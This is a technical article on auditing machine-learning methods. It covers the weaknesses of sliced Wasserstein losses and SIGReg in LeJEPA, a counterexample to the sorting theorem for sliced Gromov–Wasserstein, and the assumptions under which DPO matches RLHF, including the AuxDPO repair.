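A larger version of sets A and B shows how little correlations between coordinates affect the sliced distance. Take two Gaussian clouds in 1,000 dimensions with mean zero and variance 1 in every coordinate. In one cloud, coordinates 1 and 2 have correlation +0.9, as do 3 and 4, and so on; in the other, these correlations are −0.9. The squared Wasserstein distance between the clouds is about 1,128. The formula gives a sliced distance of zero, and the exact squared value, averaged over all slices, is about 0.0016. If the clouds differed instead by a shift with the same squared Wasserstein distance, the squared sliced distance would be 1.13, about 700 times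 larger. With batches of 256 points, the smaller value would be lost in noise, because chance differences in spread alone give two batches from the *same* cloud a squared sliced distance of about 0.004.

The formula requires weak dependence, which means the correlation between two coordinates must fall quickly as their positions in the list get further apart. Nadjahi and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the error shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/8), and in their experiments it shrank faster. They note that real data such as images can violate the condition. For example, if one hidden factor moves all the coordinates together, slices differ greatly in variance and the formula fails.

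Nadjahi and colleagues present the formula as an improvement, and it did no harm in their application. They trained image generators with a loss that compares features of real and generated images. A second network, the discriminator, learns features that separate the two. Adding a term that keeps the features weakly dependent improved the images. With that term, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) on a dataset of celebrity faces was 24.1 using 10,000 slices and 23.7 using the formula. In this setup the slices evidently added little information beyond the means and total variances, and the discriminator made up for the missing information by finding features in which those differed.

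Random slices also weaken differences confined to a few coordinates. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) compares simulated particle showers in a detector with 6,480 cells. If a model gets k of D cells wrong, the error in a typical slice is multiplied by √(k/D), so an error in 1% of the cells appears at a tenth of its strength. A test that examined each cell separately detected a difference at 2.4 standard deviations with batches of 1,000 and 3.1 with batches of 5,000, while the tests based on slices found none. Projections onto the axes cannot tell A and B apart, but they worked better here, so the right projections depend on the kind of difference one needs to detect.

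### SIGReg, a normality test used as a loss

The most closely studied recent case comes from representation learning, in which a network called an encoder learns to turn images into useful lists of numbers, or embeddings. It is relevant here, though it isn't an alignment method, because it also replaces a high-dimensional comparison with an average over slices, and because its critics ran the stricter form of the paired-input test.

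When an encoder is trained to give similar embeddings to different views of the same image, such as two crops, the easiest solution is to give every image the same embedding or to use only a few of the available dimensions. This is called collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) adds a regularizer, a term meant to prevent collapse by pushing the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun choose this target because they don't know in advance what the embeddings will be used for. They prove that if the variances are unequal, there is always some task on which a regularized linear model fitted to the embeddings has a larger bias than it would with equal variances.

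Their regularizer is called SIGReg, for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization. On each slice it computes the Epps–Pulley statistic, which measures how far the projections are from a standard Gaussian:

T(θ) = N · ∫ |φ_θ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt.

N is the batch size, φ_θ is the characteristic function of the projected batch, e^(−t²/2) is that of a standard Gaussian, and w gives less weight to large t. SIGReg is the average of T over the slices, 256 by default in the published code.

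By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions match in the full space exactly when they match on all slices. Balestriero and LeCun prove their test valid for the maximum of T over the slices, but the code uses the average as a heuristic, because a maximum would send a gradient through only one slice. The code also only approximates two limits, since the number of slices and the batch size are both finite.

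Balestriero and LeCun pay most attention to the number of slices, L. They bound the average mismatch on unseen slices by a quantity proportional to L^(−2α/(d−1)), where d is the dimension and α measures how smooth the distribution is. In 64 dimensions, doubling the number of slices lowers the bound by only 2% if α = 1, but cuts it to a quarter if α = 63. They argue that embeddings are smooth enough in practice. They also draw new slices at each step, and report that 16 fresh slices easily outperform thousands of fixed ones. But the bound assumes a perfect match on the slices used, which a finite batch never achieves.

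LeJEPA includes a kind of paired-input test. It takes 100 points from a Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions and rearranges two of the coordinates into an X shape with the same variances and no correlation. Minimizing SIGReg with ten random slices per step pulled the X back towards a round cloud. This shows that SIGReg can repair this fault, but it doesn't rule out that other bad batches have a low loss.

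### Flattened batches that pass the test

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for such batches. They placed 256 points in a randomly oriented 48-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space, leaving a quarter of the dimensions unused. They then used gradient descent to move the points within the subspace and minimize SIGReg. A batch passed if its SIGReg score was below the 95th percentile of 1,000 control batches drawn from a 64-dimensional Gaussian.

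Every batch confined to 48 dimensions passed and scored lower than every control. The test also passed 90% of the batches confined to 32 dimensions, half the space. Using more slices didn't help, but with a batch of 1,024 the test correctly rejected the 48-dimensional batches.

Das and Chaudhari explain this by looking at the variance along a slice. Suppose the points fill r of d dimensions evenly and their total variance is d, as it should be. A slice usually lies partly inside the subspace and partly outside it. The inside part has too much variance and the outside part has none, and in high dimensions the two nearly cancel. The variance along a random slice is 1 on average, and from slice to slice it varies around 1 with a variance of

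2(d − r) / (r(d + 2)).

For d = 64 and r = 48 this is 0.0101, a standard deviation of 0.10, so most slices have a variance between 0.9 and 1.1. A true Gaussian batch shows almost the same scatter by chance, because the measured variance of N samples has a variance of about 2/N, or 0.0078 for N = 256. A larger batch reduces this chance scatter but not the 0.0101. Neither expression depends on the number of slices, so adding slices only measures the same small difference more precisely.

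| Dimensions | Dimensions filled | Batch size | 2(d−r)/(r(d+2)) | 2/N | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 48 | 256 | 0.0101 | 0.0078 | 1.3 | All pass |
| 256 | 64 | 256 | 0.0233 | 0.0078 | 3.0 | Passes |
| 64 | 32 | 256 | 0.0303 | 0.0078 | 3.9 | 90% pass |
| 64 | 48 | 1,024 | 0.0101 | 0.0020 | 5.2 | Rejected |

A rough calculation from their formulas shows why the limit lies at a ratio between 4 and 5. A Gaussian batch scores above zero because random points are unevenly spaced on every slice. With the weight in LeJEPA's code, this unevenness adds about 1.06 to the average score. Gradient descent can lower the score by spacing the points more evenly than chance does, and this can offset the penalty for missing dimensions. That penalty is about 0.12 times N times the variance between slices, and it reaches 1.06 when the ratio is about 4.4. By this estimate, detecting that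 a quarter of the dimensions are unused takes a batch of roughly 900 in 64 dimensions and 3,400 in 256.

The result is limited, because the same formulas show that an ordinary Gaussian batch confined to 48 dimensions still has the uneven spacing and scores about 29% above the controls on average. The batches that scored below the controls did so because gradient descent had arranged their points. A real encoder has less freedom to arrange points this way, since one set of weights must place every image in the dataset, and the images and slices change at each step.

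Das and Chaudhari therefore also examined trained encoders, using the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the embeddings. The ratio equals the dimension d when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as one direction dominates. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 64-dimensional embeddings of 10,000 images, an encoder trained with SIGReg had a ratio of 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200. A sample of that size from an isotropic Gaussian would have a ratio of almost 64. The embeddings are clearly not isotropic, but this doesn't prove that the weak test is the reason, because the other term in the loss, which pulls views of the same image together, may also be pushing the embeddings away from the target.

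They report a second paired-input test, in which one embedding in a batch of 256 is an exact copy of another. SIGReg rises by only 0.8%, well within the variation among controls. It is debatable whether this insensitivity is a fault, because if the dataset contains the same image twice, the two copies should have the same embedding, and a loss that penalized this would do harm.

### A regularizer without random slices

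Das and Chaudhari replace SIGReg with PolarReg, a loss based on polar coordinates. A vector follows the isotropic Gaussian exactly when its magnitude has a certain known distribution, its direction is uniform over the sphere, and the magnitude and direction are independent. PolarReg still uses one-dimensional comparisons. It sorts the magnitudes in a batch and compares them with the expected quantiles, then does the same for the inner products between the directions of each pair of images.

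The inner products distinguish flattened batches from uniform ones. If 256 directions are spread uniformly in 64 dimensions, their average squared inner product is about 0.0156 and varies between batches by only about 0.0001. If the directions lie in 48 dimensions, a geometric bound puts the average at 0.0170 or more however they are arranged, so gradient descent can't get below that. The penalty rejected every flattened batch that SIGReg had passed.

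PolarReg deliberately leaves out the third condition, independence. The loss term that pulls views together is smaller if images whose views disagree get short embeddings. Suppose the available magnitudes are 1 and 2, and the disagreements of two images are 0.1 and 0.4. The term is the sum of squared magnitude times disagreement, so it is 0.8 if the more ambiguous image gets the shorter embedding and 1.7 if the clearer one does. Magnitude therefore comes to depend on the image, which is incompatible with an isotropic Gaussian. The table shows results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after 100 epochs. Accuracy is that of a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings, and a higher dependence score means that magnitude and direction are more closely linked.

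| Regularizer | Accuracy | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| Polar penalties with independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| Polar penalties without independence | 81.0% | 114.7 |
| PolarReg, final version | 82.4% | |

Enforcing the stated target more faithfully raised accuracy by about one point, and dropping part of the target raised it by another. SIGReg therefore seems to have both faults described in the first section, because its surrogate seems to enforce the target only weakly and the target seems too strict. The final version of PolarReg moves each embedding towards a computed position instead of adding the penalties to the loss, which makes the method less sensitive to its settings.

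On the full ImageNet, with a medium-sized encoder and 100 epochs, PolarReg reached 75.5% and LeJEPA 72.1%. With a larger encoder, they reached 77.2% and 75.6%. PolarReg also needs much less memory than SIGReg, using 0.14 GB instead of 34 GB at a batch size of 2,048. But older methods that rely on training heuristics, which LeJEPA was meant to make unnecessary, still do better with the medium-sized encoder. After 400 epochs, DINO reached 78.2% and iBOT 79.8%, compared with 76.7% for PolarReg.

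LeJEPA learned useful features despite SIGReg's weakness. Balestriero and LeCun report 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a very large encoder. A regularizer that prevents total collapse may be enough to learn such features, even if the embeddings remain far from isotropic.

### Later work by LeJEPA's first author, and by others

As of early December 2026, Balestriero and LeCun are not known to have replied directly to the critique. But Balestriero had already helped to describe a different weakness in June, when *VISReg* (Wu, Balestriero and Levine, 2026) showed that SIGReg's gradient disappears as the embeddings collapse. If all the embeddings sit at the origin, the loss is high, but moving one slightly in either direction changes the loss by the same amount, so the slope is zero. VISReg controls the variance of each coordinate with a separate term and uses the sliced Wasserstein distance for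 the shape of the distribution. It still relies on slices, and PolarReg outperformed it by 1.8 points with the larger encoder after 400 epochs.

Wu and colleagues also found that accuracy was best when the number of slices exceeded the number of dimensions. This can be consistent with the finding that more slices don't help, because too few slices leave directions unconstrained within a step, but once there are enough, batch size becomes the limit. *KerJEPA* (2025) supports this explanation. Its Gaussian-kernel variants, some with 1,024 slices, one with infinitely many and one with no slicing, all scored between 90.3% and 91.3%. Its formula for the limit of infinitely many slices does make training more stable, because it removes the randomness of sampling slices.

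In October, *LocaLeJEPA* (2026), another paper Balestriero co-authored, kept the slices but replaced the Gaussian target with a uniform distribution over a ball. Other papers have adjusted their claims instead. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) applies SIGReg to embeddings scaled to length 1, which can't follow a Gaussian distribution. The paper acknowledges this and describes the regularizer as discouraging collapse rather than enforcing an exact distribution.

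Even a perfect test of the distribution would not show what the embeddings encode. Swapping the embeddings of two images does not change SIGReg, because it depends only on the set of points and not on which image each belongs to. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (2026) gives similar counterexamples, comparing representations with different content under the same Gaussian regularizer. The other term in the loss therefore has to determine what the embeddings encode.

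### Sliced losses and language models

Sliced losses have so far been little used to align language models. The one preference-alignment method in Nguyen's survey of sliced transport, AOT, uses no slices. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a transport distance that takes the meaning of words into account, but it uses the Sinkhorn distance, which smooths the full transport problem instead of slicing it.

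Sliced distances are more commonly used to compare representations, where the paired-input test takes one line of code. If a model embeds videos and their captions in the same space, shuffling the captions leaves the sliced distance between the two sets of embeddings unchanged, although almost every video now has the wrong caption. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found the corresponding effect in real models. It compared the sliced distance with the error that remains after rotating one set of embeddings onto the other, which depends on the pairing. Measures that use the pairing better explained how well a model retrieves the right video for a text.

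The closest use in training is in compression. In *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss...*, Cao, Yin and Aref (2026) store each of a model's parameters in very few bits and use a sliced loss to keep the compressed model's internal outputs close to the original's. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this recovered between 4% and 20% of the accuracy lost with an existing compression method. Shuffling the outputs would not change this sliced loss either, but Cao and colleagues add it to a mean squared error, which preserves the pairing by comparing each output with its own original.

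## Checking that a closed-form solution is correct: sliced Gromov–Wasserstein

The sliced distances in the previous section rely on a theorem that sorting finds the optimal matching between points on a line. Other methods rely on a closed-form solution (a formula or simple recipe for the exact optimum) that turns out to be wrong. The third check compares the recipe with an exhaustive search on small inputs, and separately tests each invariance the method should have. Sliced Gromov–Wasserstein, a fast way to compare sets of points in different spaces, fails both tests, though its developers pointed out one of the failures themselves.

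### Comparing sets by their internal distances

The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two sets through the distances inside each of them. For two sets of n equally weighted points and squared Euclidean distances, its square is the smallest value, over all one-to-one matchings σ, of

(1/n²) · Σ ( ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² − ‖y_σ(i) − y_σ(k)‖² )²,

where the sum runs over all i and k. The formula never compares an x directly with a y, so the sets can have different dimensions, and shifting or rotating either one changes nothing. This suits the internal representations of neural networks, which often come in an arbitrary rotation or order, as Vayer, Tavenard and colleagues (2019), in *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein*, point out.

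Matching is harder under Gromov–Wasserstein than in ordinary transport, where each pair of matched points contributes to the objective independently of the other pairs. Every term in the Gromov–Wasserstein objective involves two pairs, which makes the problem quadratic and, in general, NP-hard.

Vayer and colleagues proposed to project both sets of points onto random lines, solve the problem on each line and average the results. For the one-dimensional problem, they stated as a theorem that, with squared distances, the best matching is always either the sorted order (smallest with smallest) or the reverse-sorted order (smallest with largest). The code then only has to sort both lists and keep the better of the two matchings, which made it possible to compare sets of a million points in about a second. For 3D meshes of a galloping horse, with about 9,000 vertices each, the method cut the time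 per comparison from around 30 minutes to 1.5 seconds, and a plot of the resulting distances still showed the cycle of the gallop.

### A counterexample with seven points

Expanding the square in the formula leaves only one part that depends on the matching, the product of the two distances. Minimizing the Gromov–Wasserstein distance on a line is therefore the same as maximizing the score

F(σ) = Σ (xᵢ − xₖ)² (y_σ(i) − y_σ(k))², summed over pairs i < k.

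Beinert, Heiss and Steidl (2022), in *On Assignment Problems Related to Gromov–Wasserstein Distances on the Real Line*, disproved the theorem with a family of examples. For squared distances, their construction works from seven points upwards. It is easiest to follow when some of the points coincide:

x = (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), y = (−1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The five zeros in x are at distance 0 from one another, so only pairs that include −1 or 1 add to the score.

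| Matching | Partners of x = −1 and x = 1 | Both ends | Left end with zeros | Right end with zeros | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | −1 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Reverse-sorted | 0 and −1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Cyclic shift | −1 and −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The cyclic shift moves the first y to the end and every other y one place to the left. It scores higher than both orders that the theorem allows. Of the 5,040 possible matchings, 240 score 10, 2,400 score 9 and 2,400 score 4. Sorting therefore gives a squared distance of 36/49 (0.73), while the true value is 32/49 (0.65).

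The theorem covers only distinct numbers, so Beinert and colleagues spread the coinciding points slightly apart. With a spacing of 0.01, the sorted and reverse-sorted orders both score 9.79 and the cyclic shift scores 10.51.

The error grows with the number of points. In the version with coinciding points, sorting scores n + 2 and the cyclic shift scores 2n − 4, so they tie at n = 6. At n = 100, the scores are 102 and 196, and sorting overestimates the squared distance by a factor of more than 12. The counterexample works for every positive power, so it also refutes Vayer and colleagues' conjecture that their theorem holds for plain distances and higher powers. For plain distances, five points are enough.

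### The faulty step in the proof

Beinert and colleagues refute the theorem without discussing its proof, but one can find the error in the original paper's supplement. If both sets are first shifted to have an average of zero, the score becomes

F(σ) = constant + n · Σ xᵢ² y_σ(i)² + 2 · (Σ xᵢ y_σ(i))².

The last part, the correlation term, is largest for the sorted or the reverse-sorted order. The middle part, the spread term, is large when points far from the center are matched with points far from the center, whichever side each is on. In the seven-point example, sorting gives 4.14 for the spread term and 2 for the correlation term. The cyclic shift gives 7.14 and 0, so its total is higher by 1.

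The proof relies on a first-order condition. It writes the score as a function of two copies of the matching and fixes one copy at the optimum. The optimal matching must then also solve the linear problem that remains for the other copy. This step is valid only if the two copies are interchangeable, as in the symmetric form that *On the existence of Monge maps for the Gromov-Wasserstein problem* (Dumont, Lacombe and Vialard, 2022) uses for the same condition. Vayer and colleagues put the whole spread term into the fixed copy, so it becomes a constant and drops out. This leaves only the correlation term, for which sorting is optimal. In a symmetric version, half of the spread term would remain. Fixing the other copy instead would have exposed the mistake, because the whole spread term would have remained.

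The argument does work if products xᵢxₖ replace the squared distances. The objective then depends on the matching only through (Σ xᵢ y_σ(i))², so the best order is always sorted or reverse-sorted. *Sliced Inner Product Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) studies a sliced distance of this kind. However, Dumont and colleagues note that the inner-product version is not invariant to shifts.

### Searching small cases exhaustively

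Short of a machine-checked proof, exhaustive search is the best protection against such an error. Scoring all 5,040 matchings of seven points means multiplying about 106,000 pairs of distances, which takes a fraction of a second. Choosing the inputs is harder, because a test on random ones could easily miss the error. Beinert and colleagues report numerical evidence that one of the two sorted orders is often optimal, though nobody knows how often, and Dumont and colleagues prove that one of them is optimal under certain conditions on the two sets.

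A coarse grid is a better choice. There are 36 ways to place seven points on the values −1, 0 and 1, which makes 1,296 pairs of sets and about 6.5 million matchings. One of those pairs is the counterexample. The points can coincide in this search because the score varies continuously, so a clear gap remains if they are moved slightly apart. The number of points also matters, because within this family a search that stopped at six would have found only a tie.

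One can also search for counterexamples by optimization, as Dumont and colleagues did. They found numerical evidence that, for some continuous distributions on a line, the best plan must split the mass at a point between two destinations. No rule that assigns each point a single partner, including sorting, could produce such a plan.

For equal-sized sets, sorting always returns a possible matching, so the computed value is never below the true one, and the audit entry changes from "equality" to "upper bound". The computed value is also zero exactly when the true one-dimensional distance is zero, because a matching on a line that preserves all pairwise distances must be a shift or a reflection, which keeps or reverses the order of the points. A loss of zero is therefore still reliable, but larger values may rank sets wrongly.

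### Testing invariance to rotation

Even if the solution were correct on every line, the average over lines might not keep the properties of the full distance. Testing an invariance means transforming one of the sets and checking whether the loss changes, with enough slices to keep sampling noise small.

The point sets A = {(1,1), (−1,−1)} and B = {(1,−1), (−1,1)} from the first section suit this check because B is A rotated by 90 degrees. With two points, both matchings give the same objective value, so the result doesn't depend on the false theorem. On a slice at angle θ, the squared distance between the two projected points is 4(1 + sin 2θ) for A and 4(1 − sin 2θ) for B. The squared one-dimensional Gromov–Wasserstein distance is therefore 32 sin² 2θ, which averages 16 over all directions. The table compares this average with the result for a collapsed set, whose two points coincide.

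| Set compared with A | Gromov–Wasserstein, squared | Sliced version | Rotation-invariant sliced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a rotated copy | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Collapsed set | 32 | 12 | 12 |

The full distance between A and B is zero, but the sliced distance from A is larger for B than for a set that has lost all its structure. This happens because the sliced version projects both sets onto the same line, so its value depends on their relative orientation. It is still invariant to shifts, since a shift moves all of a set's projected points by the same amount. When the sets have different dimensions, the default is to pad the smaller space with zeros, and the result then depends on which coordinates hold the zeros.

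Vayer and colleagues state that the sliced version loses invariance to rotation. To restore it, they minimize the sliced value over all rotations and reflections of one set, or over all ways of embedding it when the dimensions differ (last column of the table). In a test on two spirals of 100 points, this minimized version stayed constant as one spiral turned, as did the full distance, while the plain sliced version clearly changed. The extra search took about ten iterations in their experiments, but the computation per iteration includes a term that grows with the cube of the dimension, so they describe it as practical for small dimensions.

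The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the best rotation. If A and B are at an angle φ to each other, the sliced value is 16 sin² φ. It peaks at 90 degrees, where its slope is zero, so a gradient search that starts there and averages over all directions would never move. Starting from several random rotations reduces this risk.

### What has replaced the theorem

According to Nguyen, the one-dimensional problem had no known closed form as of 2025, but practitioners still use sorting because it is often right. Newer methods do not need an exact formula.

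*A Novel Sliced Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (2025) builds on lower bounds that are easier to compute. One of these compares the list of all pairwise distances in one set with the list in the other. Such a bound needs its own paired-input test. For example, {0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17} and {0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17} contain the same 15 distances, so the bound is zero, but no shift or reflection turns one set into the other. A stronger bound, which compares the distances from each point separately, distinguishes them.

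*Min Generalized Sliced Gromov Wasserstein* (2026) keeps the sorting but first learns a nonlinear function that rearranges the projected points. Some rearrangement always leads to the best matching on the line, but the optimizer has to find it. The method scores its matching with the original objective in the full space, which gives an upper bound on the true distance. Computing a lower bound as well would show how large the error can be.

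### Solvers in recent alignment work

A method can use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance without using the false theorem. Three recent methods from multimodal alignment and reinforcement learning use the distance without one-dimensional sorting.

*MIRROR* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) trains models that process images and text so that relations among words carry over to the matching parts of an image. It takes the matching from the model's attention, which links each text token to image tokens, holds it fixed, and solves for the distances that the image tokens should have. This problem does have a correct closed form. Each target distance is a weighted average of text distances, because an average minimizes squared error. If attention is spread evenly, however, all the averages are equal and no relations remain, so the method uses only the attention heads with the most concentrated attention.

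The step from this solution to the training loss should also be labeled as an approximation. The original objective weights each pair of image tokens by the product of the attention the two tokens receive, while the training loss weights all pairs equally. If the image distances can take any values, the same distances minimize both. But a real network may not be able to reach those distances, and minimizing the two losses can then give different results.

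*Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's sampled answers with an average answer to find unusual reasoning steps, which then get more or less credit in training. The method holds one copy of the matching fixed, pairing the first token with the first and the last with the last. The Gromov–Wasserstein term then reduces to the squared difference between two tokens' relative positions, and the Sinkhorn algorithm solves a smoothed version of the remaining transport problem. Distances between positions alone can't distinguish a sequence from its reversal, but the fixed end points can, so the method is no longer invariant to reversal. Losing this invariance is an advantage here because reversing an argument changes it.

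*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Gromov–Wasserstein matching to transfer human preferences from familiar robotics tasks to a new one. The paper describes the usual solver as Sinkhorn iterations with an entropy term, which smooths the matching. Such a solver can smooth the matching too much or return a local optimum. For two sets of seven equally weighted points, one can measure the error by comparing the solver's objective value with the lowest value among all 5,040 one-to-one matchings.

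## Checking the assumptions behind a closed-form reparameterization: direct preference optimization

The closed-form solution behind direct preference optimization (DPO) is correct, unlike the sorting rule for Gromov–Wasserstein distances. DPO uses this solution to skip a stage of training, a technique called closed-form reparameterization, but it reaches the same policy as the full procedure only under several assumptions. The fourth check is to mark where the derivation uses each assumption, then drop the assumptions one at a time in a problem small enough to solve the target objective directly, and compare that solution with DPO's.

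### The derivation, line by line

With its KL term written out, the RLHF objective from the first section is, for a single prompt x,

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))],

where y is drawn from π. To find the maximum, Rafailov and colleagues move the reward inside the logarithm. The expression in brackets equals −β · log(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))), and the denominator π_ref · e^(r/β) is Z(x) times the optimal policy π* from the first section. Therefore

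J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique maximum. The remaining steps solve for the reward, insert it into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the result to data by maximum likelihood. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, this gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

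| Line | Expression | Label | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximize J(π) | Target objective | |
| 2 | J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) | Equality | The reference gives every response a positive probability |
| 3 | The best policy is π* | Equality | The model can represent π* |
| 4 | The reward is β times the log-ratio of π*, plus β log Z(x) | Equality | As in line 2 |
| 5 | A response's chance of winning is σ of β times the difference in log-ratios | Equality | Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model |
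| 6 | Only π* minimizes the expected DPO loss | Equality | The compared pairs connect all responses, directly or through others |
| 7 | Minimize the DPO loss on a dataset | Limit | There are enough comparisons to estimate the win rates |

Rafailov and colleagues state the assumption in line 3 in their appendix, where they derive the optimum for "a general non-parametric policy class". They also prove that any reward can be turned into β times the log-ratio of some policy by adding a constant for each prompt, and that only one choice of constants does this. Expressing rewards through policies therefore loses no generality. But the theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, and a given network may have no setting of its weights that produces it.

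### A policy class that is too small

Line 2 holds for any policy, so even when the model can't represent π*, RLHF with an accurate reward picks the available policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO instead picks the policy whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, measured by a KL divergence for each pair and weighted by how often that pair occurs in the data. Both measures are zero at π*, so the two methods agree if π* is available, but otherwise they can disagree.

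Gopalan and colleagues show this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely, so its expected reward is 2. Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising the probability of response 1 always lowers that of response 2.

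Let β = 2, and suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards by 2θ, so DPO sets θ = 0.5. The probabilities become 51%, 19% and 31%. Response 2, the best one, loses almost half its probability, and the expected reward falls to 1.88. The table shows how the result changes with the data, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization.

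| Most common comparison | θ | Expected reward | J, including the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| All pairs equally common | −0.21 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| *Direct maximum of J* | −0.33 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| *Reference* | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

(Gopalan and colleagues use an approximation that is accurate for large β. At β = 2 it puts the maximum at θ = −0.25, with a reward of 2.09.)

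When most comparisons are between 2 and 3, DPO raises the reward but moves so far from the reference that J falls below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower J. The KL penalty is zero at the reference, so any policy with a higher J must also have a higher expected reward.

The example requires a few comparisons of the other pairs, because if annotators compared only responses 1 and 3, no method, including RLHF, could learn that response 2 is the best. With unlimited data, even a 1% share for each of the other pairs is enough to determine all the rewards, but DPO still ends at θ = 0.45. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the total.

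Adding a second parameter lets the policy represent any distribution over the three responses. DPO then reaches π*, with an expected reward of 2.32, for every mix of comparisons that includes all three pairs, which confirms that the policy class is the cause.

This suggests a test for real models, where nobody can compute π*. If the assumptions in lines 2 to 6 hold and data are plentiful, weighting some pairs more heavily doesn't move the minimum of the DPO loss. One can therefore train twice, weighting the pairs differently each time, and check whether the two policies differ more than policies from runs that differ only in random seed. A much larger difference would suggest that the model can't represent π*, or that no reward fits the preferences.

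Limits on training can have the same effect as a small policy class. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the constraints inevitably imposed during optimization can undermine the claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF with an optimal reward. The paper rederives the DPO loss as a Gaussian estimation problem, without relying on that equivalence. If so, DPO could still be a reasonable method, but its closeness to RLHF would need separate evidence.

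### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair based on how RLHF behaves near the reference policy. For large β, RLHF moves the policy one small step from the reference. The direction of that step depends on the rewards only through the sum of π_ref(y) · r(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) over all responses. In the example, the three gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the sum is (r₁ − r₂)/3 and the reward of response 3 does not affect the step.

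AuxDPO adds a free number δ to the implicit reward of each response, constrained so that the δ's contribute nothing to this sum. In the example, δ₁ must equal δ₂, while δ₃ can take any value. The δ's account for the mismatch with response 3, so θ only has to fit the difference between responses 1 and 2. At β = 2, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.25 for any mix that includes all three pairs. Its expected reward is 2.09, slightly below the true maximum of 2.13, because the method relies on the large-β approximation.

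In a numerical test with β = 1, 50 of 60 comparisons were between responses 1 and 3. DPO ended with an expected reward of about 1.9 and AuxDPO with 2.2. When each pair was compared equally often, DPO reached 2.17, so AuxDPO's repair made little difference in that case.

The gains on language models were larger. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, which consists of exam questions with ten possible answers each. They trained it on either general preference data or MMLU-Pro questions that were not in the test. DPOP is a variant of DPO with a penalty that keeps chosen responses likely.

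| Method | General preference data | MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also came first in nearly all comparisons of how well three models distinguish chosen from rejected responses, though IPO did better in one with a 1-billion-parameter model. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was especially clear when only a small part of the network was trainable, as one would expect if a limited policy class causes the problem. The language-model experiments did not include two-stage RLHF, the method whose solution AuxDPO is meant to recover. AuxDPO also reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

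The step from the theory to the code is a heuristic, and the audit should include it too. In the theory, the constraint covers all possible responses, which far outnumber the parameters, so many different δ's satisfy it. The code for large models applies the constraint to a small batch. A handful of gradients in a space of 8 billion dimensions are almost always linearly independent, and then only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly. Gopalan and colleagues use a soft penalty and a term that keeps δ away from zero, so the constraint holds only approximately. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving each training example its own adjustable number rather than from the geometry that motivated the method.

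### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

A larger network doesn't help if the preferences themselves violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 1 beats 3, each 73% of the time. The order is consistent, but the win rates don't fit the model. Under the model, a 73% win rate means a reward difference of 1, so responses 1 and 3 should differ by 2, and response 1 should beat 3 88% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards predict 66% for the first two pairs and 80% for the third.

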